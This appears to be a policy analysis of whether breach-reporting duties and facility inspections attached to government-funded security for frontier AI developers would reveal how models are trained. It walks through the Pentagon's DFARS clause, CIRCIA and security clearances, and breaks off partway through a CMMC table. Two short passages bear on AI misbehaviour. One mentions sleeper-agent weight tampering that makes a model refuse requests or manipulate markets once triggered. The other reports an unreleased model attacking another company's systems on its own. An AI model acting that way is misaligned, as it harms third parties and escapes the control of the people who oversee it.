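# Breach reporting and facility inspection duties as conditions of government-funded AI security

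## What the duties would be attached to, and what visibility means

The United States government attaches security duties to its defence contracts. A contractor that discovers an intruder in its systems may have to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours, and one that wants to hold protected information may have to let assessors check its buildings and networks first. Several researchers now want governments to pay some or all of the cost of protecting the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence against theft and sabotage, and governments could easily attach the same two duties to that funding. A government that did so would learn about a company's defences, but it is much less clear whether it would also routinely learn which models the company was training and how. Hardly anyone has written about that question directly.

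The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Their most valuable asset is their model weights, the numbers that training adjusts inside the very large mathematical function that makes up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips process data for weeks or months and gradually adjust the weights. Developers usually start with one long run on a huge body of text and other material (pre-training), then use further runs to reinforce correct answers and wanted behaviour. Analysts at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cite a reported figure of 25,000 chips and about 30 megawatts for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That is roughly as much power as 25,000 American households use. IFP's 2025 report *Special Compute Zones* deals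 with planned sites more than a hundred times bigger.

A state that wants such a model can either spend what the developer spent or steal the weights. IFP points out that a stolen model costs relatively little to deploy and misuse. In an August 2026 report on AI systems that do AI research, IFP put the American lead over China in model capability at about eight months and warned that theft could quickly erase it; a thief could also use the stolen model to help train the next one. Developers also have other secrets worth stealing. In December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and much of the government's cybersecurity, urged agencies to upgrade their encryption after discoveries by frontier developers, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing* noted that thieves might go after any code-breaking methods the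 companies find.

Sabotage would alter the weights in place. IFP's essay on what it calls AI sleeper agents describes tampering that lies dormant until a particular phrase makes the model refuse requests, target allies or manipulate share prices. Intruders could also skew a model's answers less dramatically, a risk that *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists alongside the loss of training data.

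In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, published a five-level scale that ranks protection by the attackers it can stop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines the top level, Security Level 5 (SL5), as protection that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable hacking organisations. Level 4 should stop the same organisations' routine attacks. Frontier developers are some way below both levels. Security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below Level 3, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. That account is second-hand, but it is consistent with Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026, in which the company conceded that its measures would not stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques.

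### Proposals for public money and services

RAND's researchers also found that preventing theft by a determined state may be impossible without government help. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) uses this finding to argue that security may be beyond the private sector. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, has since proposed a spending plan in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for IFP. The essay calls for a national effort over two to three years and gives two reasons why the market will not provide the needed security. First, companies bear only a fraction of the harm if somebody compromises their systems. For example, a trigger that a foreign state hides for use in wartime does the developer no harm in peacetime. Second, a company that spends heavily on security will fall behind rivals that do not.

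The money would go to software, hardware, personnel, facilities and shared support. For example, federal agencies would fund research on tamper-resistant chips and develop screening for employees with access to sensitive systems. The expensive part is a set of highly secure data centres, which IFP expects to need tens of billions of dollars at full scale. For smaller versions, IFP's August 2026 report quotes RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for an enterprise-scale site. Nevo's stated aim is "optionality", so that the country could raise protection quickly if it had to. He leaves open whether companies would adopt the tools by choice, for a reward or under compulsion.

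Nevo's plan contains no duty to report breaches. Its closest provisions are protocols for employees who notice suspicious activity or receive threats, and channels for sharing intelligence about attackers. Its quarterly security tests would be more intrusive than an ordinary inspection. Teams led by the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials, and companies would have to fix critical findings quickly. The government would also own the full-scale data centres and run them with private partners, much as the Department of Energy runs its national laboratories, so it would hardly need a report to know that someone was using them for a training run. But the pilot sites that IFP wants first would run finished models and do no pre-training, so for some years the government might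 own the safest place to keep weights and learn nothing from it about how developers make them.

Special Compute Zones would involve a different bargain. The government would open federal land, speed up permits and help finance power plants for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, and IFP wants it to demand security commitments in return from the AI and computing firms that benefit. Energy is what these firms find hardest to get, so it is a better inducement than cash. The commitments include Level 3 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's scheme for assessing contractors' security, and the "High" baseline of FedRAMP, the government's scheme for approving cloud services for its own use. IFP does not think these standards are enough against the best state hackers, so it also wants agencies to help with design, staff screening and penetration testing.

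The list of commitments has no breach-reporting rule of its own. Inspection comes through the standards, since certification means that somebody checks. As a precedent for conditions on public money, IFP points to the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories. The Commerce Department can require recipients to report regularly on their security measures and can take the money back if they break the terms. Those reports cover how well a factory guards its processes. IFP's 2025 submission to the White House ties federal help to security requirements in one recommendation. In a separate recommendation, it argues that national security officials need timely information about unreleased models, which would come from a stronger government testing team. IFP does not make providing that information a condition of federal help.

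No government appears to run a funded programme like either of these. The nearest thing is an American order from June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In it, President Trump gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, which ran out in early October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure advanced AI. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff, better protection for data centres, and technical support like that given to defence contractors. The memorandum sets no budget, depends on Congress for funds, and requires no breach reports or inspections in return. An earlier order, from July 2025, does promise support for large data centres that could include loans, loan guarantees and grants, but going by PolicyRisk's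 *President Orders Fast-Pass for AI Data Centers on Uncle Sam's Land* (2025), its purpose was to speed up construction. In August 2026 IFP was still recommending that the government build a prototype secure cluster.

*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a non-profit project in which more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies and national security officials, are drafting an SL5 roadmap and standard. A future funding programme would probably borrow from this work.

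### Three legal routes to a duty

A government can put a reporting or inspection duty on a company by attaching it to funding, by writing it into a contract to buy the company's product, or by passing a law. How much the funding adds depends on which of these the government uses.

A funding condition is a duty that a company accepts in exchange for public money or services. It binds only companies that take the help, and the usual penalty for breaking it is losing that help. President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, for example, set conditions that went slightly beyond security. Companies running frontier data centres on federal sites had to meet technical security standards and, according to PolicyRisk's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, sign a memorandum of understanding on collaborative research with the AI Safety Institute,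 the government's model-testing body.

A procurement clause places duties on companies that sell to the government. The Pentagon's 72-hour rule is one example, and Congress has taken a step towards more. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of security standards for AI systems, according to S2i2's *From Frontier Models to Frontline Networks*. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) outlines a scheme that would authorise developers for federal use if they report incidents, scan for vulnerabilities and submit to periodic audits by an outside assessor. A developer that does not sell to the government is not bound by any of these requirements. Clauses can also require companies to disclose changes to their models. Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially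 modify an AI system on which soldiers depend without the government's knowledge and approval. Officials would then learn about changes to models they already use, but not about models still in training.

A general law would bind every developer above some threshold, whether or not it seeks government support. In the version Mitch and colleagues outline, developers would register their models, undergo audits and in-person inspections, file quarterly risk reports and face government penetration tests, with penalties that include suspension of operations. Congress is considering bills of this type but has not enacted one. According to IFP, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential reports on catastrophic risks from models in internal use.

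A frontier developer might accept public money to harden a data centre and agree to report breaches there. If it already sells models to the Pentagon under a clause with the same duty, the condition extends that duty only to systems the clause does not cover. If Congress passes a law requiring the same reports from everyone, the condition adds nothing. The condition matters most when the developer does little government business and no such law covers it, or when it requires more than contract and law do. In those cases the developer is also freest to refuse. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict terms could put companies off seeking federal authorisation. Their warning seems to apply to subsidies too, especially for companies that can raise billions on their own. IFP's choice of power and permits as the reward is one answer, because a developer cannot simply buy a faster permit.

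A fourth arrangement in the RAND comparison is voluntary cooperation, which imposes no duty. The NSPM-11 partnerships fit there, at least as the memorandum describes them.

### Routine visibility

Visibility means information that reaches a government, whatever the government then does with it. Routine visibility is information that a government receives regularly or on request, without a breach having to happen. It includes the quarterly risk reports in RAND's model law but not a notice that hackers have got into a developer's network, however detailed the notice is. The FRONTIER Act would provide for both regular confidential reports and urgent notices after incidents.

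Being routine is a matter of timing, and an annual check on locks and passwords can be perfectly routine while showing nothing about model development. So the content needs a measure as well. Seven things cover most of what a government might want to know about a frontier developer's models:

1. **That a training run is planned or under way.** Notice beforehand gives officials weeks or months to prepare. Notice afterwards gives them a finished model.
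2. **Its computing scale and location.** How many chips the developer is using, for how long, and in which data centres.
3. **Its data and methods.** What the developer trains on, and how it divides its effort between pre-training and the later stages. Much of this is trade secret.
4. **Capabilities measured during training.** Test results while the model is still taking shape, for instance on hacking or on biology that could help a weapons maker.
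5. **Use of the model inside the company before release.** Developers put new models to work on their own research first, and IFP counts the gap between internal and public models among the things outsiders need to know.
6. **Who can reach the weights and where copies are held.** This covers employees, contractors and cloud providers, and every place where a copy is stored.
7. **Harmful or unauthorised behaviour by the model.** In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure company, with no human intruder involved.

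Only the sixth clearly concerns whoever guards the weights. A protector would also want to know where a run is taking place, and perhaps when it will finish, but could defend a data centre quite well without knowing the training data or the test scores.

Governments have a legal right to very little of this information. Most of what IFP wants companies to disclose about their research falls under no disclosure requirement, and IFP says that neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have obliged OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. Companies voluntarily provide most of what American officials do receive. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes the Commerce Department testing centre's voluntary agreements with frontier developers, and a voluntary framework, set up by an executive order of June 2026, for sharing models with the government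 before release. These arrangements should give officials some view of capabilities, the fourth item, but testing a nearly finished model does not show how its scores changed during training. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA has a key role in the programme and wants access to all models, but that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

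## The view that breach reports would show governments breaches and little else

The government receives a breach report only after something has gone wrong. One can therefore argue that, under a reporting duty attached to security funding, officials would learn when a frontier developer had lost control of a system or a file, but almost nothing about the models it was training. Nobody appears to have published this argument about frontier developers, so the case for it has to rest on the text of the rules.

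The two most likely models are both American. One is the clause that puts the 72-hour duty into Pentagon contracts. The other is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), a general law that will require companies in important industries to report serious breaches. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps companies defend their networks, wrote the rule that will put CIRCIA into effect, but the rule is not yet in force.

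### The Pentagon clause

The Pentagon puts a standard clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), into most of its contracts. The clause is part of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's additions to the government's general purchasing rules. It defines a "cyber incident" as actions taken through computer networks that compromise an information system or the information in it, or that have an actual or potentially adverse effect on either. The definition requires little harm, so an intruder who gains access to a protected server but takes nothing has probably caused an incident. But the action must go through a network, so an employee who carries a file out of the building on a portable drive might not cause one, even though the clause elsewhere counts copying information to unauthorised media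 as a compromise.

A contractor has to report an incident if it affects covered defense information, a system that handles such information, or the contractor's ability to provide support that the contract labels operationally critical. Covered defense information is unclassified material that the government controls, such as restricted engineering drawings. Operationally critical support includes airlift, sealift and logistics for forces in an operation. AI models seem unlikely to carry that label soon.

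After discovering an incident, the contractor must review what happened, identifying the compromised computers, servers, user accounts and specific data and examining other systems on its network that the intruder may have reached. It must also report to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovery, a term the clause does not define. The review may well take longer than three days, so the report could contain little detail.

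The clause refers contractors to the Pentagon's reporting portal, DIBNet, for the elements a report must include. A contractor that has found and isolated malicious software must send a copy to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center.

The contractor must also keep complete copies of all the systems it knows the intruder affected, along with the relevant monitoring records and captured network traffic, for at least 90 days after it files the report. During that time the Pentagon can request the copies or decline them. On request, the contractor must also provide any other information or equipment needed for a forensic analysis. If the Pentagon decides to assess the damage, the contracting officer will ask for everything the contractor has preserved.

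These duties extend to cloud providers and subcontractors. A contractor that keeps covered defense information with an outside cloud provider must ensure the provider follows the same rules on reporting, malware, preservation and forensic access. This matters for developers that rent their chips, since the provider may hold the evidence of a breach. Subcontractors report straight to the Pentagon and give the company above them only the incident's reference number. A developer that supplied a model to a larger defence firm could therefore report a theft without telling that firm anything about the model.

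The clause is almost unchanged after a large rewrite of the DFARS, the Pentagon's purchasing rules. In December 2025 the Pentagon began replacing the DFARS part by part through class deviations, which instruct contracting officers to use new text before the formal rule changes. According to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026), the new parts took effect on 1 February 2026 and public rulemaking will follow. The policy on breach reports has moved from *Subpart 204.73* to section 240.370 of the *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul* (2026), issued by the Department of War (the current administration's name for the Pentagon). The clause keeps its number and its 72-hour limit, and JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* also lists it among the things that did not change. The public rulemaking could still alter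 it.

### Whether model weights are covered defense information

Whether the clause would apply to the theft of a frontier model depends largely on whether the weights count as covered defense information, which must meet two conditions. First, it must be controlled technical information with a military or space application, or other information in the government's registry of controlled unclassified information, and a law, regulation or government-wide policy must call for its protection. All the registry's categories count, according to the notice that settled the present definition (Federal Register, 2016). Second, either the Pentagon must have supplied the information and identified it in the contract, or the contractor must have collected, developed, used or stored it in support of performing the contract.

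Ordinary commercial weights seem to fail both tests. A developer that trains a general model with its own money, to sell to anyone, has not developed it in support of a Pentagon contract. No law or policy seems to place such weights in a controlled category either. This is a reading of the definitions, since no official guidance appears to exist, and a government lawyer might read them more broadly. The clause counts data sets, source code and executable code as technical information, so being software, or something close to it, would not exclude weights.

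A model that a developer had adapted with restricted Pentagon data, say for aircraft maintenance, would be a much stronger candidate, because its weights would have a military application and would exist because of the contract. An intermediate case would be a copy of a commercial model that the Pentagon held on its own network. That copy might count as controlled information, but this would not obviously change the status of the developer's own copy.

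The clause can still apply to commercial weights, because it also covers incidents that affect a covered *system*. If a developer stored checkpoints on the same system as controlled Pentagon data, an intruder who broke in to copy a checkpoint would trigger the reporting duty whatever the status of the weights. A developer that kept its Pentagon work on a separate network would avoid this. Many would do so anyway for security, and the theft of their weights, their most valuable asset, would then fall outside the duty.

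Some developers might never have the clause in their contracts, because Pentagon buyers leave it out when buying only commercially available off-the-shelf items. A company that sold the Pentagon the same product it sold to everyone else could try to use this exemption, although lawyers might disagree about whether access to a model over the internet is an "item".

Anyone who copied the clause into a funding condition would therefore have to change its trigger, or the theft that the funding was supposed to prevent might go unreported. Declaring in the agreement that weights are covered defense information might not be enough, because the definition also depends on a law, regulation or government-wide policy. It would be simpler to require the same reports, copies and access whenever an incident affects model weights or the systems that hold them.

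### CIRCIA

CIRCIA applies to companies because of what they do, so a company cannot avoid it by turning down public money. CISA proposed the reporting rule in April 2024, in *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024). The rule would cover any organisation in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors that either exceeds federal small-business size standards or meets a criterion specific to its sector, according to Fein, Skeath and Leslie's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026) gives an estimate of 316,244 affected entities. CISA put the cost of the rule at more than $2.6 billion, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024).

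AI is not one of the 16 sectors, but information technology is, and the leading frontier developers are far too large to be small businesses, so they would presumably be covered. However, many participants at the meetings CISA held in June 2026 wanted it to drop the size criterion. A developer would then be covered only if it met one of the sector criteria, which would depend on the wording CISA chose.

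The proposed CIRCIA rule exempts federal agencies (Jenner & Block, *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*, 2024). So an agency that ran the government-owned data centres in Nevo's plan would not have to report to CISA under CIRCIA, though federal civilian agencies already have to report incidents under other rules. A company training a model there would probably have its own duty to report.

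The proposed rule defines a cyber incident as an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes" information or an information system without lawful authority, which leaves out the potential harms that the Pentagon clause includes. The incident must also be substantial. Fein and colleagues list four ways to qualify:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious effect on safety and resilience
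- significant disruption of operations
- a significant compromise through a third party

One is enough, and the affected system need not itself be critical infrastructure. A research cluster that served no customers would count. Stealing weights would most naturally be a loss of confidentiality, and altering them in place would be a loss of integrity. Theft by an insider with a portable drive also fits this definition better than the Pentagon's, because this one doesn't require a network to be involved.

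A company would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it (Cleary Gottlieb, 2024). It would have to preserve related data and records for at least two years, compared with the Pentagon's 90 days, though the CIRCIA duty does not centre on full copies of machines. It would also have to report substantially new or different information after its first report (Covington, *CISA Proposes Rules for Critical Infrastructure Cyber Incident Reporting*, 2024). When companies complained at the June meetings about how much they would have to include within 72 hours, CISA pointed to these supplemental reports in response.

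Under the proposal, as Jenner & Block describes it, CISA could also request information from a covered company that it suspected of failing to report an incident or a ransom payment, and could then issue a subpoena. CISA could not use this power just to check on a training run, because the power depends on a suspected breach.

The reports would go through a CISA website, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA*. The best guide to the questions may be the form CISA already uses for voluntary reports and those required by existing rules, which it updated in November 2026. Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026) reports that the form includes questions about whether the incident involved malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques or an insider. It also uses terms from a standard catalogue of attackers' methods,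 so that analysts can link reports from different victims. CISA estimates that a response takes 30 minutes, including gathering the information. A company could hardly describe a training run in that time, and none of the questions in Help Net Security's account calls for that. The comparison is imperfect, because Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* notes that CISA has not said whether it will use this form under CIRCIA, and the proposed rule seems to require more information.

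None of this binds private companies yet. CISA missed both a statutory deadline in October 2025 for the final rule and its own target of September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House office that reviews regulations on 1 October, and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026) reported that it was still under review on 11 November. There was no news of its publication by 4 December. Reviews can take up to 90 days, so this one could last until the end of December, and National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. The final text is not public, and *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley, says it is unclear how far CISA has changed its proposal, so the coverage and contents described above could still change.

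### An example: an intruder copies a checkpoint

Suppose a developer is training an unreleased model on 100,000 chips. The developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are intermediate copies of the model, so that training can resume if machines fail. Someone who steals a checkpoint can run the unfinished model or continue training it.

Both duties apply only if the developer holds a Pentagon contract containing the clause, some controlled Pentagon data shares a storage system with the checkpoints, and CIRCIA is in force in the form CISA proposed. Suppose also that the model has 2 trillion weights at two bytes each, making a 4-terabyte file, and that the intruder uses an employee's stolen login to get in and copies the file nine days before anybody notices. The hours in the table run from the first alert and are illustrative.

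| Time | What happens at the company | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|
| Nine days before | The intruder copies the checkpoint | Nothing |
| Hour 0 | Monitoring software flags an unexplained transfer of 4 terabytes | Nothing |
| Hour 8 | Staff confirm that an outsider used the login. The Pentagon's 72 hours begin | Nothing |
| Hour 30 | Staff establish that the file was a checkpoint. CIRCIA's 72 hours begin | Nothing |
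| Hour 80 | The company reports to the Pentagon. The 90 days of preservation begin | A first account of the compromised machines, accounts and data, plus any malware |
| Hour 102 | The company reports to CISA | An account of the incident and how it happened |
| Day 12 | The company pays the intruder to unlock some servers | Nothing |
| Day 13 | The company reports the payment | A ransom report |
| Day 20 | Staff find that the intruder also took training code | A supplemental report to CISA |
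| Day 93 | The company may delete its images, unless the Pentagon has asked for them | Images, if the Pentagon asked in time |
| After two years | The company may delete the records it kept for CIRCIA | Nothing further |

The Pentagon clause's clock starts first because it requires only a potentially adverse effect, and an outsider using a stolen login on a protected system meets that test. CIRCIA's clock starts only when the company believes the harm was substantial, and at hour 8 it does not yet know what it has lost. The Pentagon learns of the theft about 12 days after it happened, and CISA about 13 days after. If the monitoring software had missed the transfer, neither clock would have started.

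The company might also have to report twice. CIRCIA has an exception for companies that send substantially similar information to another federal agency in a similar time, if that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. In its proposal, CISA did not identify any existing duty that would qualify. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). The Pentagon clause would be an obvious candidate for the exception, but until the text appears, the company has to plan to report twice.

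The preservation duty could be a minor chore or a serious disruption, depending on how far the intruder got. Suppose the intruder touched 40 servers, each with 30 terabytes of local storage, and a shared storage pool of 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes). Full images would take up about 11 petabytes. Keeping them for 90 days at an assumed $10 per terabyte per month would cost around $340,000, and copying them at one terabyte a second would take about three hours.

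If investigators cannot rule out any part of the cluster, the images would have to cover all of it. At eight chips to a server, 100,000 chips means 12,500 servers and 375 petabytes of local storage. Shared storage for data and checkpoints might add another 200 petabytes, bringing the total to 575 petabytes. Storing the images for 90 days would cost about $17 million at the same price, and copying at the same speed would take nearly a week. If the training run had to stop in the meantime, and the chips were worth $2 an hour each, the idle time would cost about $32 million more. All these inputs are rough guesses, and a company could reduce the disruption by copying machines in batches. Still, the cost gives the company a strong reason to work out quickly which systems the intruder reached, and a shorter list of systems would leave the government less to ask for.

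### What officials would learn

The table scores the example on each of the seven kinds of information about model development set out earlier. A score of 0 means that officials would learn nothing useful, 1 that they would get a partial view, and 2 a substantial one. The scores for forensic access assume that the Pentagon asks for images of the affected systems and that those systems were used in the training run. The scores are judgements and could reasonably be a point higher or lower.

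| Kind of information | Pentagon report | CIRCIA report | Forensic access | Same run, no breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a training run is planned or under way | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Computing scale and location | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Data and methods | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Capabilities measured during training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Use inside the company before release | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Who can reach the weights, and where copies are | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
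| Harmful or unauthorised behaviour by the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 14 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 0 |

The written reports would score badly. Officials would learn that a training run existed, because the thief took a checkpoint from it, but only halfway through the run and perhaps without any idea of when it would finish. They would learn the names of some servers, probably the site, and which accounts the intruder had used to reach the weights, but not everyone who had access or every place where copies are stored. The reports would probably not mention training data or test scores, because nobody needs those to investigate a stolen login. They would score zero on harmful behaviour by the model because the intruder in this example is human. Incidents that a model itself causes raise a different question about the definitions.

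Without a breach, every item scores zero. The developer could start and finish the run, test the model and use it in its own research without either duty producing any document about it. This is the best argument for the view, and it does not depend on companies being secretive, because a developer that complied perfectly would still have nothing to report. If the security funding worked, breaches would become rarer, so the government would receive even fewer reports from the developers it had helped most.

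### Objections to the view

The most serious objection concerns forensic access. Besides traces of an intruder, a server in a training cluster may hold the training code, settings that show how many chips the developer is using and how it has organised the run, samples of the data, and logs of test results. Someone who examined a full image of the server could learn more about the developer's methods than a company would normally put in a written risk report. The Pentagon clause plainly provides for contractors handing over such material, with special rules for trade secrets and other commercially sensitive information, and *Subpart 204.73* says that unauthorised use or disclosure could cause a contractor "substantial competitive harm".

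This access has limits. The Pentagon has to ask for it, the duty to preserve covers only systems that the company knows the intruder affected, and any further access must be necessary for a forensic analysis. An analyst who wants to know how an intruder moved between machines has little reason to study the learning schedule. But the clause does not require the removal of weights or training code from the images first, and it largely lets the Pentagon decide what an analysis needs. Whether officials could put what they find to other uses is a separate legal question. The view seems right about reports but wrong about serious breaches in which the Pentagon asks for the machines.

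Companies have also objected that CIRCIA reports would collect too much information. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) mentions commenters' "significant concerns" about reporting requirements that would gather sensitive information from victims. Fein and colleagues report that at the June meetings some participants warned about the security risk of collecting information on companies' system architecture, controls and unfixed vulnerabilities, because a database of it would itself be a target for hackers.

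That is a good reason for CISA to ask for less, but it weakens the view only slightly. Officials could learn something about a cluster's size and location from its system architecture, and information about controls could help them see who can reach the weights. They would learn little from either about what a developer is training or how capable the model is. CISA also told participants that it was open to suggestions for narrowing what reports must contain, so the final rule may ask for less than the proposal did.

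A better objection is that many reports together could bring governments closer to routine visibility than any single report would. Critics of CIRCIA expect its broad definition to flood CISA with low-impact reports, and the Pentagon's low bar for harm could have a similar effect on contractors. A frontier developer is a constant target, so it might file many reports a year. Each would name a few machines or accounts, and an analyst who put them together might work out where the developer's main clusters were, which ones it was expanding and perhaps when a large run began. But the picture would be patchy, since it would depend on where intruders struck, and it would show little about data, methods or test results.

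Officials could also change the questions on the forms. The Pentagon sets the required elements of a report on its portal, so it may be able to add to them without amending each contract, and CISA has just shown with its existing form how easily an agency can ask for more detail. Either agency could ask whether the incident affected an unreleased model and what that model could do. In the checkpoint example, this would raise the capabilities score from 0 to 1 or even 2, but the last column would stay at 0 because a company with no breach never fills in the form.

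For a developer that CIRCIA already covered, copying the Pentagon clause into a funding condition would add a lower harm threshold for reporting, a duty to keep full system images for 90 days, and access for forensic analysts. The images and analyst access would be the government's main gain from the funding, but officials could also learn the most about a training run from them, so developers would have good reason to contest them before signing. They might ask that analysts work only on company premises, or for permission to remove weights and training data from the images. The second request would be hard to grant in the checkpoint case, because the files a company would most want to remove are the ones the intruder went after.

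## The view that security inspections would show governments how models are developed

A breach reporting duty produces no reports in a year without breaches, but inspections still take place. To check that model weights are secure, an inspector must first find out where the copies are, which machines store or process them, and who can log in to those machines. On a training cluster, the answers describe much of the training run. Inspections also recur, and the company has to report certain changes between them. A government that paid for security and inspected it in return might therefore get a regular look at model development without passing a law about AI.

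Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, but some people come close. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold wants the government to audit the data centres of companies that build high-risk models, vet and clear their staff, and treat the models and the methods behind them as state secrets. He describes the security spending as a co-investment by the government. Senator Jim Banks has introduced a bill that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report regularly on their security. He said it would give the department "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats", according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Both men are mainly worried about spies, so the claim that officials would also see how companies develop models has to rest on the text of the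 inspection rules.

### Facility clearances

An American company needs a facility clearance before it can hold classified information on its own premises. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (eCFR, 2020) sets out the federal regulations, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does the inspections for the Pentagon and many other departments.

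A company can get a clearance only if a government agency, or a contractor that already has one, sponsors it for classified work. A funding programme could easily create the need for a clearance. The partnerships that President Trump ordered in June 2026 include threat intelligence, much of which is secret, and a developer would need a clearance to keep secret material at its offices.

DCSA first looks at who owns and runs the company. The company must name its key managers and complete a form about foreign ownership, control or influence. If a foreign investor has too much power, DCSA can require safeguards such as a board of cleared American citizens. The company must also appoint security officials, including one who runs a programme to detect insider threats.

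The later inspections could be intrusive. Under eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, officials may examine employees and "all areas and receptacles under the control of the contractor". They usually give notice but don't have to. They decide how often to inspect and how much to examine based on risk, and a company that refuses to take part cannot keep its clearance. The company must also arrange for officials to interview employees in private. At least once a year it must inspect itself, covering its classified systems and its insider threat programme, and write a formal report that DCSA can read at the next review. A senior manager certifies each year that this has been done.

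eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* lists what a company must report between inspections. The list includes changes of ownership and key managers, material changes in foreign influence, and talks that could reasonably lead to foreign control. The company must also report suspicious contacts with cleared staff, adverse information about them, and changes in its ability to store classified material. Frontier developers have raised money from foreign state funds, so the reports on foreign influence could be frequent. They would show officials who was financing model development. None of the listed changes is the start of a training run.

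For cleared contractors, the same rule limits how much the government can learn from forensic access after a serious breach. The company has to provide only what Pentagon staff need to determine whether an intruder took information created by or for the Pentagon. That would not cover a checkpoint the developer had trained for itself. The ordinary contract clause has no such limit, so a developer subject to both might argue about which applied.

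Britain's facility security clearance, formerly List X, works in much the same way. A company needs it to hold material marked SECRET or above on its premises, and a government contracting authority has to sponsor the application. The company makes a board member and a security controller responsible for security, and it must report changes such as a new owner. The contracting authority sends the company a letter identifying which parts of the work are secret. What inspections showed the government about how a developer builds its models would depend almost entirely on whether the authority listed weights or training methods in that letter.

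### Secure rooms for intelligence material

Some intelligence needs more protection than an ordinary clearance provides, usually because it could reveal a source or a method of collection. Companies may keep it only in rooms that meet Intelligence Community Directive 705, which the Director of National Intelligence issued, and the specifications under it. DCSA's *The NISPOM Rule* says contractors must meet these specifications as well as obtain the usual approval.

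An accrediting official from the relevant intelligence agency decides whether to approve a room. The company submits floor plans and a long checklist covering walls, doors, locks, alarms, telephone lines and equipment, and specialists may check whether electronic signals could escape. After approval, the company needs permission to make significant alterations. Under the federal rule in FindLaw's *§ 32.148.3 Security review*, agencies should normally review accredited facilities no more than once a year, at irregular intervals, but they can return earlier if they have a specific reason.

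This procedure would show officials little about AI if the room were an office where a few employees read intelligence reports. They would learn more if a developer built a whole data hall to the same standard, since the plans would include the hall's location and size and the equipment list might include the chips. The check for escaping signals could also be informative. Arnold cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI describing an attack in which hackers reconstruct the architecture of a small model from the power consumption of the hardware running it. A technician testing a hall for leaks would measure the same kind of signal, but would only need to know how strong it was outside the walls, which takes much less work than reconstructing a model.

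### CMMC and the phase now in force

CMMC covers unclassified information and was supposed to replace contractors' assurances about their own security with outside checks. Level 1 covers routine contract information, Level 2 covers the controlled information described earlier, and Level 3 protects the most sensitive controlled information against highly skilled attackers. Each of the three levels adds requirements from published government standards, as Morgan Lewis (2026) and SecurityWeek explain.

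| Level | Security requirements | Who was meant to assess | Position since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | The company, every year | In force |
| 2 | 110 | The company or an accredited private assessor, every three years | Only self-assessment in force |
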